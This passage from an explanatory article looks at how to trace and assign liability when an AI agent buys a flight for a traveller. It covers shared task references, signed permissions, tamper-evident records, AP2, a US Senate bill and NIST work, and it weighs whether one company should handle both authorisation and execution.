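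The companies may also use different identifiers for the same agent or customer. The shop might recognise the agent provider without knowing which of its agents placed the order, and the payment company might identify the customer by a different number. Luitel encountered a similar problem in doctoral research on data breaches, where an organisation's history split into several incomplete records whenever its identifier changed.

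Luitel argues that evidence from several companies is useful only if five things are in place:

| Requirement | For the 500-euro flight |
|---|---|
| A verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task | The agent provider signs a record that this agent is buying this traveller's flight |
| Limits specific to the task | One ticket on 12 March, at most 500 euros |
| A link between all the companies' records | The provider, airline and payment company store the same task reference |
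| A check before each action | Example Air compares the booking with the limits before it issues the ticket |
| Records that reveal later changes | Nobody can quietly change 500 to 650 after a complaint |

The task reference is a random identifier for one job. It accompanies every request, contains no name or account number, and gives the agent no permission by itself. Several companies would store it and could use it to connect a customer's activities across their services, so Luitel recommends making it short-lived and showing it only to companies involved in the task.

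Luitel would also have the agent provider keep the user's original words alongside the limits it derived from them. In our example, an investigator could then see that the traveller wrote "12 March" and that the provider lost the date when it turned her request into a permission. That would probably settle the dispute over the wrong date, which AP2's hashes can't do. Luitel's scheme is an untested proposal, and it needs competing companies to agree on a common reference.

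AP2 meets some of these requirements but doesn't decide who bears the loss, as Luitel notes. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent permission. But it wouldn't expressly require companies to connect their records from the user's request to the final result. NIST's first project on agent identity, proposed in February 2026, covers agents working inside organisations and leaves consumer agents that deal with outside companies for later.

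### One company to pursue, and the evidence it holds

A customer seems better off if one company both authorises and executes the purchase. She makes one complaint and doesn't have to find out which component failed. When the work is split, Example Air can point to a valid order from the agent provider, while the provider can blame the airline's ticketing system. Most people would give up on a loss of 100 euros long before working out who was right.

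The argument against this is that Example Air would then hold nearly all the evidence about its own mistake. It could have falsified the records or, without any dishonesty, kept too few of them. How much this matters depends on which failure she is complaining about:

| Failure | What her card statement shows | What she still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | A normal charge | That she asked for 12 March |
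| Charge above the limit | 620 euros | That her limit was 500 euros |
| Two tickets | Two charges | That she wanted only one |
| Money taken, no ticket | One charge | Very little, since the airline would have to show that it issued a ticket |

Having only one company to pursue, the airline, is a clear advantage for a buyer whose ticket is missing. It usually helps with a duplicate too, since few people want two seats on the same flight in the same name. Her card issuer has an independent record of the charges and can take the money back from the airline. If the date is wrong or the purchase exceeded her limit, the case depends on what she asked for, and the airline holds the record of that.

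Splitting the work only partly solves this problem. If a separate provider runs the agent, she would have to claim against the same company that stores the chat in which she asked for 12 March. That company has as much reason as the airline to produce an unhelpful record. An independent wallet that keeps her signed permission would help prove the 500-euro limit, but not the date, which the permission left out.

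The traveller needs her own copy of the request, the signed permission and the receipts, stored where neither the airline nor the agent provider can change it. With that copy, she would generally be better off dealing with one company for everything. She could also have a single company to pursue without that company handling both authorisation and execution. Example Air could agree to handle every complaint about tickets it sells, then recover its losses from the agent provider under their contract. The traveller would have her money back while the airline and the provider argued about who caused the mistake. Goodwin recommends something close to this when it advises companies to make their customer agreements, merchant terms and chargeback procedures consistent.
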